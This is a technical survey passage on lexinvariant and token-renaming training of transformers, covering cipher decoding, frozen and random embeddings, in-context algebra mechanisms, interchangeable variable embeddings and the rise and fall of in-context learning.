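A lexinvariant model never trains on the same set of vectors twice. Shen and Smith (2025) studied how much variety is enough for a related task in *ALICE*. They trained a transformer with 85 million parameters to turn enciphered English quotations back into plain English. The cipher changed the letters but not the spaces or punctuation. The model was given the correct plaintext during training but never the key.

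One set of experiments drew its ciphers from a fixed pool of between 10 and 10,000 and held the total number of training examples constant. A model trained on 1,000 ciphers had a low training loss but did poorly on new ciphers, while one trained on 1,500 deciphered new ones with high accuracy, even though 1,500 is a tiny fraction of the 26! (about 4 × 10²⁶) possible ciphers. Models trained on 750 or 1,000 ciphers did well on new ones early in training, then got much worse and only partly recovered. This suggests that they had begun to learn a general method before memorising the ciphers in the pool became a better way to lower the training loss. The threshold of 1,500 probably depends on model size and training length, so it may not apply to other tasks.

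Shen and Smith also tested whether the model needs embeddings that change with the cipher. A second network computed new embeddings for each input, so A could have one vector when it stood for E and another when it stood for S. This made no statistically significant difference. An ordinary embedding table is apparently enough if the renaming varies sufficiently, because later layers can infer each letter's current meaning.

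Their model got 1.09% of characters wrong in texts shorter than 128 characters and 0.06% wrong in longer ones. Ordinary language models do not automatically learn this skill. Those tested in *Rashid* (2026) could not undo a character substitution cipher even with step-by-step instructions.

### Looking up and rearranging symbols

A model that cannot rely on stored meanings might become better at using the relations among symbols in its input. Huang and colleagues tested this with two artificial tasks. In LookUp, the model has to complete the last pair in a list. For example, the answer to "A→2, C→4, G→5, C→" is 4. In Permutation, the model sees how some symbols are rearranged and has to rearrange new ones in the same way. If "A 2" becomes "2 A", then "4 D" should become "D 4". The researchers drew the symbols uniformly from the vocabulary and measured the percentage of correct answer tokens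 over 1,000 examples.

| Training text | Vocabulary | LookUp, standard | LookUp, lexinvariant | Permutation, standard | Permutation, lexinvariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | characters | 48.50 | 91.80 | 27.66 | 59.35 |
| The Pile | 32,000 tokens | 21.45 | 92.10 | 22.84 | 55.63 |
| Wiki-40B | characters | 38.25 | 59.70 | 20.77 | 60.51 |
| Wiki-40B | 32,000 tokens | 8.75 | 59.35 | 9.94 | 50.91 |
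| GitHub | characters | 42.40 | 86.65 | 21.03 | 71.59 |
| GitHub | 32,000 tokens | 4.25 | 80.20 | 8.59 | 67.39 |

The lexinvariant models did better in every comparison. Their mean accuracy was 69.6%, about three times the standard models' 22.9%, although the paper's abstract gives an average improvement of four times.

Much of the difference comes from the choice of symbols. Most of the 32,000 tokens are rare, and some may hardly ever appear in the code a model is trained on. Drawing symbols according to how common they are raised the standard models' mean accuracy to 50.1%, while that of the lexinvariant models stayed at 69.3%, so the gap shrank from 47 percentage points to 19. In one case the standard model did better, scoring 75.55% on LookUp with characters and Wikipedia text, compared with 63.45% for the lexinvariant model.

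Huang and colleagues suggest that the standard character models improved by guessing common letters, but this explanation is less convincing for the large vocabulary. The standard model trained on GitHub improved from 4.25% to 59.25% on LookUp, which is more than it could plausibly gain by guessing a few common tokens. More likely, it could already look up symbols but had poor embeddings for the rare ones. Lexinvariant training removes this weakness because it gives common and rare symbols the same kind of vector.

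The remaining 19 points suggest that this training also improves how models use structure, at least in these two tasks. They do not show whether the benefit extends to reasoning in ordinary language, where a model also needs to know what words mean.

### Renaming only some of the tokens

Huang and colleagues consider full lexinvariance too strict for most practical uses, because a text would have to explain every word and fact it relies on. They therefore tried a compromise in which only a minority of tokens lose their identity in each sequence.

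When learned embeddings are mixed with random Gaussian vectors during training, the learned embeddings often become longer than the random vectors, so the model can recognise the randomised tokens and ignore them. To avoid this, the researchers kept an ordinary embedding table, drew a random renaming of the vocabulary for each sequence, and applied it to tokens with probability p. A renamed token has a normal learned embedding, so only the context can reveal that it doesn't have its usual meaning. When p was 1, these models behaved much like those with Gaussian vectors, which agrees with Shen and Smith's finding that a changing cipher does not require changing embeddings.

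The partial version with p = 0.2 was compared with a standard model of similar size on BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models. With three worked examples in each prompt, the partial version was 25% more likely to improve the result on a task than to harm it. Taken literally, this means about five improvements for every four losses. The gains were largest on tasks that require finding information in the input.

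This is modest evidence, because the count covers only tasks whose scores changed by more than a threshold and does not show how much the average score changed. Huang and colleagues present the experiment as an illustration. They suggest that partial randomisation could make models more robust to noise and attacks, or better at transferring to new languages, but they did not test either possibility.

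### Arbitrary embeddings that stay the same

Lexinvariant training removes learned embeddings and also changes the vector for each symbol from one sequence to the next. Freezing an arbitrary embedding table removes only the learned embeddings, since each symbol keeps the same vector and later layers can still learn what that vector stands for.

In *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings*, Bochkov (2025) made token embeddings from pictures of the tokens. A program drew each token in a standard font, shrank the image to a fixed size, and converted it into a vector that stayed frozen throughout training. The models had 200 to 500 million parameters and trained on about 9 billion tokens. A 500-million-parameter model with frozen embeddings had almost the same training-loss curve as its counterpart with trainable embeddings.

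On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and university subjects, the frozen model scored 22.29% and the trainable one 11.37%. Both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and the 11% score suggests that the trainable model often failed to give a usable answer. This makes the comparison a poor measure of reasoning, so it doesn't support Bochkov's conclusion that trainable embeddings interfere with reasoning because they have to represent both the form and the meaning of a token.

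The pictures are also not entirely arbitrary, because they contain information about a token's length and spelling. When Bochkov replaced them with frozen images of random black and white pixels, a smaller model still learned, but 5 to 10 times more slowly.

A later experiment provides a better comparison. In *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?*, Bochkov (2026) numbered 49,152 tokens and wrote each number as 16 binary digits. Repeating these digits 128 times gave the 2,048 input values the model needs for each token. The models had 1.7 to 1.8 billion parameters, and each trained on 100 billion tokens. The table gives their percentage accuracy on three tests. HellaSwag asks for the most plausible of four continuations, PIQA asks for the better of two solutions to an everyday physical problem, and LAMBADA asks for the last word of a passage.

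| Input embeddings | HellaSwag | PIQA | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 57.79 | 72.69 | 47.72 |
| Fixed binary codes | 52.40 | 70.51 | 42.75 |
| Fixed codes, scrambled | 51.44 | 71.16 | 42.29 |
| Fixed codes, scaled to equal length | 53.34 | 71.49 | 44.52 |

All the models with fixed codes were well above chance on HellaSwag and PIQA, but the model with the learned table scored higher on all three tests. Scrambling the codes made little difference, so the numbering of the tokens mattered little. Scaling the vectors to equal length closed part of the gap. Adding a layer, which replaced about two thirds of the missing parameters, did not close the gap either.

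Bochkov ran each of these large models only once, so small differences between the fixed versions may be due to chance. In a smaller study with three runs per design, the fixed codes had a slightly better average perplexity than the learned table (2.36 against 2.44), but runs of the same design differed by more than that. The large models also kept a trainable unembedding matrix with about 100 million parameters, where they could still store information about each token.

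Freezing embeddings can raise perplexity much more in other kinds of model. *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language* (2026) tested a diffusion model, which generates text by gradually removing noise from vectors. With embeddings of width 16, perplexity was 25.9 when they were learned and 46.5 when they were random and frozen. With width 768, the figures were 28.4 and 69.8. The lack of stored meaning explains only part of this increase, because frozen embeddings from BERT, an older language model, still gave a perplexity of 52.7. A diffusion model may benefit particularly from learning its embeddings, because the distances between them affect how easily noise turns one token into another.

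### Training nothing but the embeddings

Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, reversed the design. They left the attention and feed-forward layers at their random starting values and trained only the token and position embeddings and the unembeddings. Any computation the model performs must therefore already be available in the random layers, and training can only find how to encode the input and read the output to use it.

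With two layers and a width of 1,024, these models scored 100% on four tasks: adding numbers modulo 199, adding ten-digit numbers, checking whether parentheses balance, and finding the value paired with a marker earlier in the sequence. On the last task, which is almost the same as LookUp, the attention patterns resembled an induction head, with each value attending to its marker and the final query attending to the matching value. At width 16, accuracy on this task fell to 7.5%.

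A high score on a lookup task with familiar symbols therefore doesn't prove that training has built a general lookup mechanism into the layers. The embeddings may instead have adapted to a mechanism that was partly there by chance. Lexinvariant training rules out this explanation because its embeddings cannot adapt.

Embedding-only training worked much less well for memorising arbitrary facts. Zhong and Andreas assigned a random number to each of 262,144 pairs of numbers. A fully trained model of width 128 learned 80.5% of the assignments, while an embedding-only model learned 4.5%. The embedding-only model had fewer trainable parameters, but it also stored only 0.41 bits in each, compared with 2.88 for the fully trained model. The layers between the embeddings and the output are evidently important for storing associations, which helps explain why models with frozen input tables can still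 learn so much.

Modelling ordinary text requires both computation and memory. On TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, the embedding-only model had a loss of 2.64 nats (a perplexity of about 14), and the fully trained model had a loss of 1.35 (about 3.9). The embedding-only model wrote largely grammatical sentences that often made little sense. It had about 10 million trainable parameters, but its loss was similar to that of a fully trained model with only 700,000.

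### Fake-English

A single consistent renaming can also show whether two languages need to share tokens for a model to connect them. Multilingual BERT, trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages, can learn a task from English examples and then perform it in another language. One explanation was that shared word pieces, such as numbers and names, lead the model to represent the languages similarly. *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?* (2019) examined how much transfer depends on this overlap by comparing pairs of languages, but languages that share more words may also have more similar grammar.

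K, Wang and colleagues (2019) separated the two in *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT*. They shifted the code number of every character in English Wikipedia by a large constant. The resulting Fake-English has the same grammar, word order and word frequencies as English, but no characters in common with any other language. They then trained BERT models on two languages at a time and tested transfer on XNLI, in which the model classifies one sentence as following from another, contradicting it, or neither.

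Removing the overlap had little effect. Accuracy fell from 72.3% to 70.9% in Spanish, from 60.1% to 59.6% in Hindi, and from 66.4% to 65.7% in Russian. On a second task, recognising names of people and places, Fake-English gave slightly higher scores than English for Spanish and Hindi, but a lower score for Russian (54.2 against 57.1).

The clearest case is transfer between English and Fake-English, a renamed copy of English. A model that learned XNLI from Fake-English examples scored 78.0% on Fake-English and 77.5% on real English, so it had matched the two languages almost perfectly even though they share no tokens. This is also the most favourable case possible, because no two natural languages have identical structures.

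The new names in Fake-English never change, so the experiment shows that structure can connect two sets of learned embeddings, but not that a model can work without learned embeddings. K and colleagues also tested which aspects of structure help. Heavy shuffling of the word pieces during pretraining lowered XNLI accuracy in Spanish from 70.9% to 62.5%, still far above the 33% expected from guessing. When they replaced the target language's sentences with random words drawn at the same frequencies, accuracy fell to 34–36% in all three languages.

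## Synthetic tasks with reshuffled symbols, and the mechanisms found inside

A language model trained on renamed text must learn spelling, grammar and much else at once, which makes it hard to tell how it uses the structure of its input. Small artificial tasks give researchers more control, because they know exactly what information each sequence contains. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (*In-Context Algebra*) trained small transformers on arithmetic problems whose symbols change meaning from one sequence to the next, then traced how the models found the answers.

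### Arithmetic with changing letters

The arithmetic takes place in finite groups. A group is a set of elements with an operation that combines any two of them into an element of the same set. The operation is associative, so (xy)z = x(yz). One element, the identity, leaves every element it is combined with unchanged. Each element also has an inverse, and combining the two gives the identity. The hours of a clock form a group under addition, known as a cyclic group. On a clock with only the hours 0, 1 and 2, for example, 2 + 2 = 1, and the identity is 0. In dihedral groups, which describe the rotations and reflections of a regular polygon, xy and yx can differ.

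Suppose that k stands for 0, b for 1 and f for 2 on the three-hour clock. A short sequence might then read:

kb=b, bb=f, fb=k, kf=f, ff=b

For the next sequence, the program assigns the letters again. If b now stands for 0, m for 1 and k for 2, the same five facts become:

bm=m, mm=k, km=b, bk=k, kk=m

The letter k is the identity in one sequence and an ordinary element in the other, so the model has to infer the letter's role from the other facts.

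The real sequences contain 200 facts, or about 1,000 tokens, written with 16 letters, an equals sign and a comma. Most sequences mix several groups, each with its own letters. The training groups are the cyclic groups with 3 to 10 elements and the dihedral groups of the triangle, square and pentagon. There are about 29 billion ways to assign letters to a group of ten elements, far too many to memorise. The main model has four layers, each with eight attention heads, and a width of 1,024, and it learns by ordinary next-token prediction.

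All 16 letters occur throughout training, in many different roles. The task therefore tests whether a model can handle relabelling, but not whether it can handle unseen tokens, because training would never have adjusted the vector for a seventeenth letter.

### Five ways to find an answer

By the end of a sequence of 200 facts, the model can answer about 90% of questions by copying an earlier fact. Todd and colleagues therefore tested it on sequences after removing both the fact in question and its reversal. The model still answered 99.4% of questions correctly. This ability appeared abruptly during training.

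The researchers considered five methods that could produce correct answers. The table shows each one applied to the three-hour clock, where k stands for 0, b for 1 and f for 2.

| Method | Facts in the sequence | Question | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copying | ff=b | ff= | The same question had the answer b |
| Commutative copying | fb=k | bf= | If order doesn't matter, the answer is k |
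| Identity recognition | kb=b | kf= | k is the identity, so the answer is f |
| Cancellation | kf=f, bf=k | ff= | f and k are ruled out, which leaves b |
| Associative composition | bb=f, fb=k, kb=b | ff= | f(bb) = (fb)b = kb = b |

Cancellation relies on the rule that combining different elements with the same element gives different results. Since kf is f and bf is k, ff cannot be f or k.

Todd and colleagues wrote each method as a short program to find out how often it could work. They ran the programs in the order of the table on 2,000 ordinary sequences and 2,000 sequences that ruled out both forms of copying, giving each program only the cases that the earlier ones could not solve. They also built a separate test set for each method that included the facts the method needs and excluded easier routes such as copying. All figures are percentages, and the coverage figures are averages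 over different context lengths.

| Method | Coverage, ordinary sequences | Coverage, no copying possible | Model's accuracy on targeted test, 50 facts | Same test, 200 facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copying | 67.9 | – | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Commutative copying | 12.1 | – | 98.0 | 99.0 |
| Identity recognition | 4.2 | 28.7 | 99.0 | 98.0 |
| Cancellation | 2.7 | 39.1 | 97.0 | 76.0 |
| Associative composition | 3.6 | 16.9 | 60.2 | 40.0 |
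| All five programs | 90.4 | 84.7 | | |
| The model | 92.4 | 87.3 | | |

The model did slightly better than all five programs together, so it must be able to answer some questions that they cannot. The true gap is probably larger than the difference in totals, because the model solved only about 60% of the associative cases in the targeted test. If this rate also holds for the sequences without copying, the five methods explain about 78 percentage points of the model's 87.3, which leaves about 9 unexplained.

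The model's accuracy on cancellation also falls in long sequences. This may be because copying was nearly always possible in long sequences during training, so the model rarely had to use another method.

### The copying head

A program that gets the same answers as the model may still work quite differently. Todd and colleagues therefore used activation patching, which replaces part of the network's internal state and measures how the output changes. For verbatim copying, they first ran the model on a sequence containing the answer and saved the output of one attention head at the final equals sign. They then ran it on a sequence where copying was impossible and inserted the saved output at the same place. The head's indirect effect is the resulting change in the probability of the copied answer:

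indirect effect = P(answer with the inserted output) − P(answer without it)

An effect close to 1 means that a single head's output alone can turn an unlikely answer into a nearly certain one. One head in the last layer had an average effect of 0.91 over 200 tests, and no other head exceeded 0.08. The same head had an average effect of 0.48 for commutative copying. It attends to the answer of the matching fact and raises that token's score. If there is no exact match, it attends to the fact with the two letters reversed.

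The head copies even when copying gives the wrong answer. In cyclic groups, where order never matters, it favoured the right answer in 97% of the commutative tests. In dihedral groups this fell to 32.5%, although the head still favoured the token it attended to most in 97% of cases. When the researchers inserted a false fact alongside a true one, giving the same question two different answers, the head raised the scores of both answers.

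The patching experiment shows that the head's output can cause the model to copy, but not that copying requires it. It also doesn't show how earlier layers found the matching fact.

### Identity and cancellation

To answer a question such as "kf=" when k is the identity, the model combines two operations. One head in the last layer raises the scores of both letters in the question. The copying head, which has no fact to copy here, attends to earlier facts that reveal the identity and lowers k's score, so the model answers f.

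Todd and colleagues found a direction in the last attention layer's output that separates questions containing the identity from all others, whichever letters or group they use. They shifted this output along the direction on 5,000 questions that did not contain the identity. The model then answered with one of the two letters in the question 99.2% of the time, but gave both almost equal scores. When they also added a false fact that made the left letter look like the identity, the model chose the right letter in 96.1% of cases. When the false fact made the right letter look like the identity, the model chose the left letter in only 79.6%. The direction and the false fact control different parts of the mechanism, as expected from the two-part explanation.

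For cancellation, the model has to keep track of which letters belong to the group and which of them are already ruled out. The researchers searched for a small set of directions that hold the list of group members, then transferred only these directions from one sequence to a second. If the directions hold the list, the model should answer with the letter that remains after the second sequence's exclusions are removed from the first sequence's members. With 16 directions, as many as there are letters, it did so in 99.8% of cases.

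A separate set of 16 directions controls the exclusions. It worked almost perfectly for ordinary questions but only about 75% of the time when the data included identity questions, which suggests that the model handles identity questions differently. Several heads contribute to the exclusions. One puts an average of 74.4% of its attention on the answers to facts with the same left letter as the question and lowers the scores of those answers. Another does the same for facts with the same right letter.

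The evidence for these directions is somewhat weaker than for the copying head, because the researchers trained the directions to produce the predicted answers. Such a search might find directions that can control the answer but that the model doesn't normally use. This is less likely because the directions for members and exclusions could not replace each other, and the search worked well only in the last attention layer.

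### Which rules transfer

The model did about as well on three eight-element groups that were absent from training as on the groups of that size it had trained on. It was also tested on quasigroups, which obey the cancellation law but need not be associative or have an identity. When the answer did not appear elsewhere in the sequence, the model got at most 50% of quasigroup questions right, but it reached 100% with about 50 facts on the questions that cancellation could settle. It scored almost zero on magmas, which have an operation but need not obey any further laws. The model can therefore apply cancellation to structures that are not groups, but its overall performance still depends on the regularities of groups.

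Todd and colleagues never let the letter a stand for the identity element in the training data. Probes for the list of excluded letters were 81–87% accurate for the other 15 letters but only 77% accurate for a, and the direction for a was mostly opposed to the others. The researchers suggest that the missing role may explain this. If so, completely preventing a model from learning about a token requires making every possible meaning equally likely, as well as changing the token's meaning in every sequence.

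The skills appeared in the same order in repeated training runs. The model learned where to put equals signs and commas, then which letters belonged to the same group, and then how to copy. Identity recognition and cancellation then improved together, and associative composition came last. Models trained on sequences that mixed more groups had fewer chances to copy and a higher training loss, but they learned to answer new questions sooner.

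### When symbols keep their meanings

Transformers trained on modular addition with fixed symbols often find a geometric solution. They place the numbers around circles, using embeddings that contain pairs of the form

(cos(2πmn/p), sin(2πmn/p))

where n is the number, p is the size of the clock and m determines how many times the numbers go around the circle. Because the coordinates are waves of different frequencies, researchers call these Fourier solutions. For a twelve-hour clock with m = 1, the embedding of each number points towards its place on the clock face. The network can then add two numbers by adding their angles. For 7 + 8, the angles are 210° and 240°, which add up to 450°, or 90° after a full turn, so the answer is 3.

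A letter that stands for 7 in one sequence and 2 in the next cannot have a fixed place on such a circle. So instead of Fourier embeddings, Todd and colleagues found rules that compare and eliminate symbols. They conclude that the task determines which kind of solution a transformer learns.

But the earlier experiments differed in more than how they named symbols. They typically trained a model on one operation and gave it each question without a list of worked facts, so the model had nothing to copy, whatever its symbols meant. A cleaner comparison would be with the same model trained on the same 200-fact sequences, but with fixed letters.

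Fixed meanings do not always produce a visible pattern in the embeddings either. *Grokking Finite-Dimensional Algebra* (2026) reports that the structure of the embedding layer hardly changed as a transformer learned to generalise, and suggests this was because the model shared its embedding and unembedding matrices. Researchers also disagree about how to interpret fixed-symbol models. *Can small transformers learn the language of Coxeter groups?* (2026) notes that one study explained models trained on group multiplication using representation theory, which describes group elements as matrices, while another used quotient groups, which are simplified versions of a group.

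### Embeddings with a shared part and a random part

The algebra model needs a new trained embedding for each new letter. *Interchangeable Token Embeddings for Extendable Vocabulary and Alpha-Equivalence* (Işık, Cinbis and Aydin Gol, 2025) presents embeddings that avoid this limitation. Two expressions are alpha-equivalent if they differ only in the names of their bound variables, such as the x in λx.x+1.

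Each embedding has two parts:

- a token with a fixed meaning, such as "and": (its own learned vector, 0)
- interchangeable token number i: (α, βᵢ)

The learned vector α is the same for all interchangeable tokens and indicates what kind of symbol they are. The random vector βᵢ, which the program redraws at every training step, distinguishes them from each other. To add a variable after training, we only need to draw another β. The output layer uses the same embedding table, so the model can write the new variable as well as read it.

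Işık and colleagues scale the two parts to equal length before joining them. Without this step, accuracy on their main test, temporal logic, fell from 90.76% to 29.53%.

The first test of the method was copying strings. The training strings had at most 5 different characters, and the test strings had up to 30. Of 27 models, 20 made no errors, and the worst model's output needed an average of one correction per string. The test succeeded with unseen tokens, but the setting was unusually favourable because every training step had already used new random vectors.

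When the test strings were also longer than the training strings, the best model needed an average of 0.38 corrections, compared with 1.85 for a model with ordinary embeddings trained with random renaming. Işık and colleagues call the significance of this difference highly questionable because repeated runs of the same design varied so much.

### Renaming in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic describes how the truth of statements changes over time. The formula "a and next b" requires a to be true now and b to be true at the next step. The model receives a formula and has to write a trace, a sequence of conditions that makes the formula true. For the formula above, a correct trace is "a; b; anything from then on". The propositions a and b are interchangeable, so "b and next a" has the same solution with the letters swapped.

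To see whether models depend on names, Işık and colleagues renamed the propositions in the training data so that they always first appeared in the same order in the trace. This left the logic intact but gave the models a misleading regularity. They then tested the models on the original, varied data.

They also measured how consistent the answers were under renaming. They gave the model n renamed versions of a problem, undid the renaming in its answers, and counted the u different answers that remained:

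consistency = 1 − (u − 1)/(n − 1)

If six versions produce two different answers, for example, the consistency is 0.8. The table gives percentages, with consistency for problems with five propositions.

| Training data | Embeddings | Correct | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 98.23 | 91.80 |
| Fixed order of names | Ordinary | 34.13 | 40.91 |
| Fixed order of names | Ordinary, with random renaming at every step | 97.96 | 98.86 |
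| Fixed order of names | Shared and random parts | 95.94 | 98.29 |

Both forms of randomisation removed almost all of the damage. Random renaming, which requires no change to the model, did slightly better than the special embeddings. As in the cipher experiments of Shen and Smith, ordinary embeddings were enough as long as their meanings kept changing.

The special embeddings were more useful when a problem had more propositions than any in training. With these embeddings, a model trained on formulas with at most 5 propositions and 35 symbols was right in 90.76% of cases on formulas with up to 10 propositions and 50 symbols. It did better than a model trained with random renaming and almost as well as one trained on problems with 10 propositions. But when Işık and Li corrected an imbalance in the training data and repeated the temporal-logic comparison, all the methods had similar accuracy.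 The differences were larger in propositional logic, where the relations between variables matter more.

Consistency also fell sharply with more propositions. With 10, it was 28.34% for the special embeddings and 25.57% for random renaming. Many formulas have several correct solutions, so a model can have low consistency and still answer correctly. In Işık and Li's tests, GPT-5.2, a general language model, solved 99.73% of propositional logic problems but had a consistency of only 1.03% on those with five variables.

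### Exact invariance

Random embeddings do not guarantee the same answer for every draw, so Işık and Li changed the architecture instead. Their model makes one copy of the input for each interchangeable token. In the copy for a, a special "this one" embedding replaces a, and a common "some other" embedding replaces all the other interchangeable tokens. "a and next b" becomes:

- copy for a: "THIS and next OTHER"
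- copy for b: "OTHER and next THIS"

The same layers process every copy. Swapping a and b in the input only swaps their two copies, so a and b are also swapped in the answer. The copies exchange information through averages, which do not depend on the order of the copies. The final score for a comes from a's copy, and the score for each token with a fixed meaning is an average over all copies.

The model trained on temporal logic with a fixed order of names got 98.24% of problems right, the same as the ordinary model trained on the original data, and its consistency was 100%. An existing model can also be converted. After one more pass through the training data, a converted model was 85.91% accurate on the larger temporal-logic problems, compared with 84.13% for a model of the same design trained from scratch.

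The compute needed for attention grows in proportion to the number of copies. This is manageable for 10 variables, but a computer program or a proof may have hundreds. The model also cannot introduce a variable that does not appear in its input, because it has no copy for that variable. This rules out many tasks in programming and mathematics for now.

### New word meanings in every episode

Researchers have also changed the meanings of words during training to teach networks to combine them. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) trained a transformer with 1.4 million parameters on 100,000 short episodes. Each episode had a new small language, in which invented words stood for coloured circles or for operations on them. For each episode, the network saw 14 examples and had to interpret 10 new instructions.

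In one such language, "dax" means red, "wif" means green and "lug" means blue. "Blicket" alternates the colours on either side of it, so "wif blicket dax" means green, red, green. "Kiki" swaps what comes before and after it, so "dax kiki lug" means blue, red. "Wif blicket dax kiki lug" therefore means blue, green, red, green. In the next episode, "lug" may be an operation and "kiki" a colour. The operations change too, so the network has to infer new rules as well as new names.

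In the most successful training run, the network's most probable answers were all correct on a language that was not in its training data. When Lake and Baroni instead sampled answers according to their probabilities, 82.4% were correct, compared with 80.7% for 25 people who learned the same language. The scores are close partly because the training included typical human errors at about the rate people make them.

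A network that trained on languages with changing word meanings, but only had to repeat answers from the examples, predicted people's responses far less well, so practice at looking up words evidently does not teach a network to combine them.

Lake and Baroni also tried a simpler form of randomisation, permuting only the meanings of words, on two existing benchmarks. In SCAN, the model translates instructions into actions, so "walk twice" becomes WALK WALK. In one test, the training data contain "jump" only by itself, and the model has to interpret instructions such as "jump around right twice". An ordinary transformer got 99.27% of these wrong, while the one trained with permuted meanings got 0.22% wrong. In COGS, the model translates English sentences into their logical form, and the error rate on new words and word combinations fell from 6.08% to 0.87%.

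However, the method had a 100% error rate on SCAN tests that required longer outputs than those in training, and on three types of new sentence structure in COGS. Permuting the meanings gives the network practice with new words in familiar structures, but not with new structures.

### How many tasks prevent memorisation

An earlier experiment shows how the number of different randomisations affects what a transformer learns. Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, used MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. They made each new task by multiplying every image by a random matrix and shuffling the labels:

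image x with label y → image Ax with label ρ(y)

The matrix A mixes all the pixels, so no input has a fixed meaning. The permutation ρ might give every 3 the label 7 and every 7 the label 0. Both stay the same within a task, so images of the same digit remain related. The transformer receives a series of labelled images and has to predict the label of the next image.

When trained on few tasks, the transformer memorised them all. It was accurate on familiar tasks from the first image, and further examples did not help. With more tasks, it used the examples to identify which familiar task it had been given, but still failed on new ones. It learned to solve new tasks only when it was large enough and trained on at least 8,192 (2¹³) different tasks. A network that received one image at a time, without labelled examples, never learned to do this. The threshold is not general, since about 1,500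 ciphers were enough for Shen and Smith's model.

Trained only on versions of the MNIST handwritten digits, Kirsch and colleagues' transformer classified pictures of clothing with 62.24% accuracy after 99 examples, where guessing would give 10%. It reached 100% on arbitrary pairs of random inputs and labels, but only 19.40% on colour photographs. An LSTM, an older type of network that compresses everything it has read into a small working memory, reached 28.12% on the clothing. Across several designs, the size of a network's working memory predicted its performance better than its number of parameters did.

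Randomisation also delayed learning, with the loss hardly falling for about 35,000 steps and then dropping sharply. Adding more tasks made this plateau longer, whereas mixing more groups in the algebra experiments made plateaus shorter. The two changes differ because mixing groups also removes opportunities to copy within a sequence.

Kirsch and colleagues could eliminate the plateau by using the same label permutation for part of every batch. The transformer memorised this permutation first and then learned the general method. In Musat and colleagues' analysis, however, memorised pairs slowed in-context learning. Both effects may be real. Some stable associations could help a network build useful early components, while too many would leave little training pressure to learn anything else. Neither experiment measures how many stable associations are too many.

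## Resetting embeddings during training, and why unseen tokens fail

Early in training, some ordinary language models learn to handle tokens without stored meanings, even though their vocabulary stays fixed and so seems not to require this ability. They later lose it, but researchers have found that erasing the embeddings from time to time preserves it. A further problem is that training gives nearly identical vectors to tokens that are in the vocabulary but never occur in the training text.

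### An ability that appears early and then disappears

Anand and colleagues traced this loss in the MultiBERTs, a family of BERT models with published copies of the weights from many points in training. For each layer of each copy, they trained a part-of-speech probe on ordinary English sentences, then tested it on their template, "The [noun] is [adjective]". The head set used the 1,500 most frequent nouns and the 1,500 most frequent adjectives, and the tail set used the least frequent ones. Two switch sets swapped the positions of the nouns and adjectives, and a final set had random vectors in both slots.

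With random vectors, the probe's accuracy at the seventh layer rose sharply early in training and then fell to chance. On the switch sets, its predictions increasingly matched a word's usual part of speech instead of the one implied by its position. Context also became less useful for familiar words. At first, the probe identified parts of speech better from the seventh layer than from the bare embeddings, but this advantage almost disappeared, and it did so sooner for frequent words than for rare ones.

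The probe makes the first result harder to interpret. It learned from real words, whose embeddings contained more and more information about their part of speech. It could have relied on this information and therefore failed on random vectors, even if the model still represented each word's role in the sentence.

A second test avoids this problem by using the model's own predictions. Anand and colleagues gave copies of Pythia-1.4B, a model that predicts text from left to right, syllogisms of the form "All X are Y. All Y are Z. Therefore, all X are". They checked whether the right answer, Z, got a higher probability than the wrong answer, Y, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. When X, Y and Z were ordinary letters, accuracy rose to nearly 100% over training. When X had a random embedding, accuracy rose briefly and then fell below 50%.

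A score below chance suggests a systematic error. A model that looks for the earlier "X are" and repeats the next word will answer Y, so Pythia may still have used the structure of the text, but with too simple a rule.

### How the training data favour memory or context

Whether a transformer relies on memory or context depends partly on its training data. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) trained models to label images of handwritten characters. Each sequence contained eight labelled images and a ninth for the model to label. Every character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could memorise the labels. In "bursty" sequences, the ninth character also appeared three times among the first eight, so the model could copy its label instead. The test used new characters with randomly assigned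 labels, so the model could only get the correct label from the context.

In-context learning improved when more of the sequences were bursty and when the training data contained more kinds of character, each of which then appeared less often. Memorisation usually became weaker as in-context learning became stronger. The two coexisted when the characters' frequencies followed a Zipf distribution:

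probability of the item with rank r ∝ 1/r^α

A larger exponent α means a greater difference between common and rare items. With α near 1, roughly the value for many natural languages, the models memorised the common characters and used context for new ones.

This balance may not last. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained similar models for up to 50 million steps, compared with 500,000 in the earlier study. Memorisation slowly replaced in-context learning, even though every training sequence contained the answer and the training loss kept falling. A moderate Zipf skew delayed the decline. L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, seemed to prevent it throughout training, but the regularised models memorised little or nothing.

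Singh and colleagues suspect that in-context learning and memorisation compete for space in the vectors that pass between layers. In-context learning lasted longer in wider models, although extra width did not consistently improve it when the training data made memorisation useless. They also suggest that memorisation eventually replaces in-context learning because attention always gives some weight to irrelevant positions, so a memorised label can bring the loss slightly closer to zero than a copied one.

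The new characters in these tests were images, so the network's image encoder could still turn them into vectors similar to those in training. Random embeddings are a harder test. Anand and colleagues repeated the task with token embeddings in place of images and found that the model abruptly lost its ability to handle random vectors, though it could still learn in context with familiar tokens.

### Common words, rare words and random vectors

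Anand and colleagues also built an artificial version of the part-of-speech task to control word frequency and ambiguity. The model receives a sequence, such as "dog is happy" or "is happy dog", and a query word. It has to produce "happy dog dog" if the query is the noun and "happy happy happy" if it is the adjective. The model therefore has to identify the query's part of speech and then copy the right words.

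The vocabulary had 10,000 items, and 10% of the nouns and adjectives could fill either slot. A model that only memorised parts of speech would have to guess for these, so it could reach at most 95% accuracy, while one that used context could reach 100%. No in-context strategy emerged when every word had a fixed part of speech, so this small advantage mattered.

The model was a six-layer BERT with tied embeddings. It soon learned to handle random vectors and then lost the ability completely, whatever the word frequencies. In most cases it still used context for familiar words, but with a Zipf exponent of 1.5 it memorised the common words and failed on the rarest words as well as on random vectors. In a list of 10,000 words with this exponent, the top tenth accounts for about 98% of all occurrences and the bottom tenth for about 0.04%, so failures on rare words hardly affect overall accuracy.

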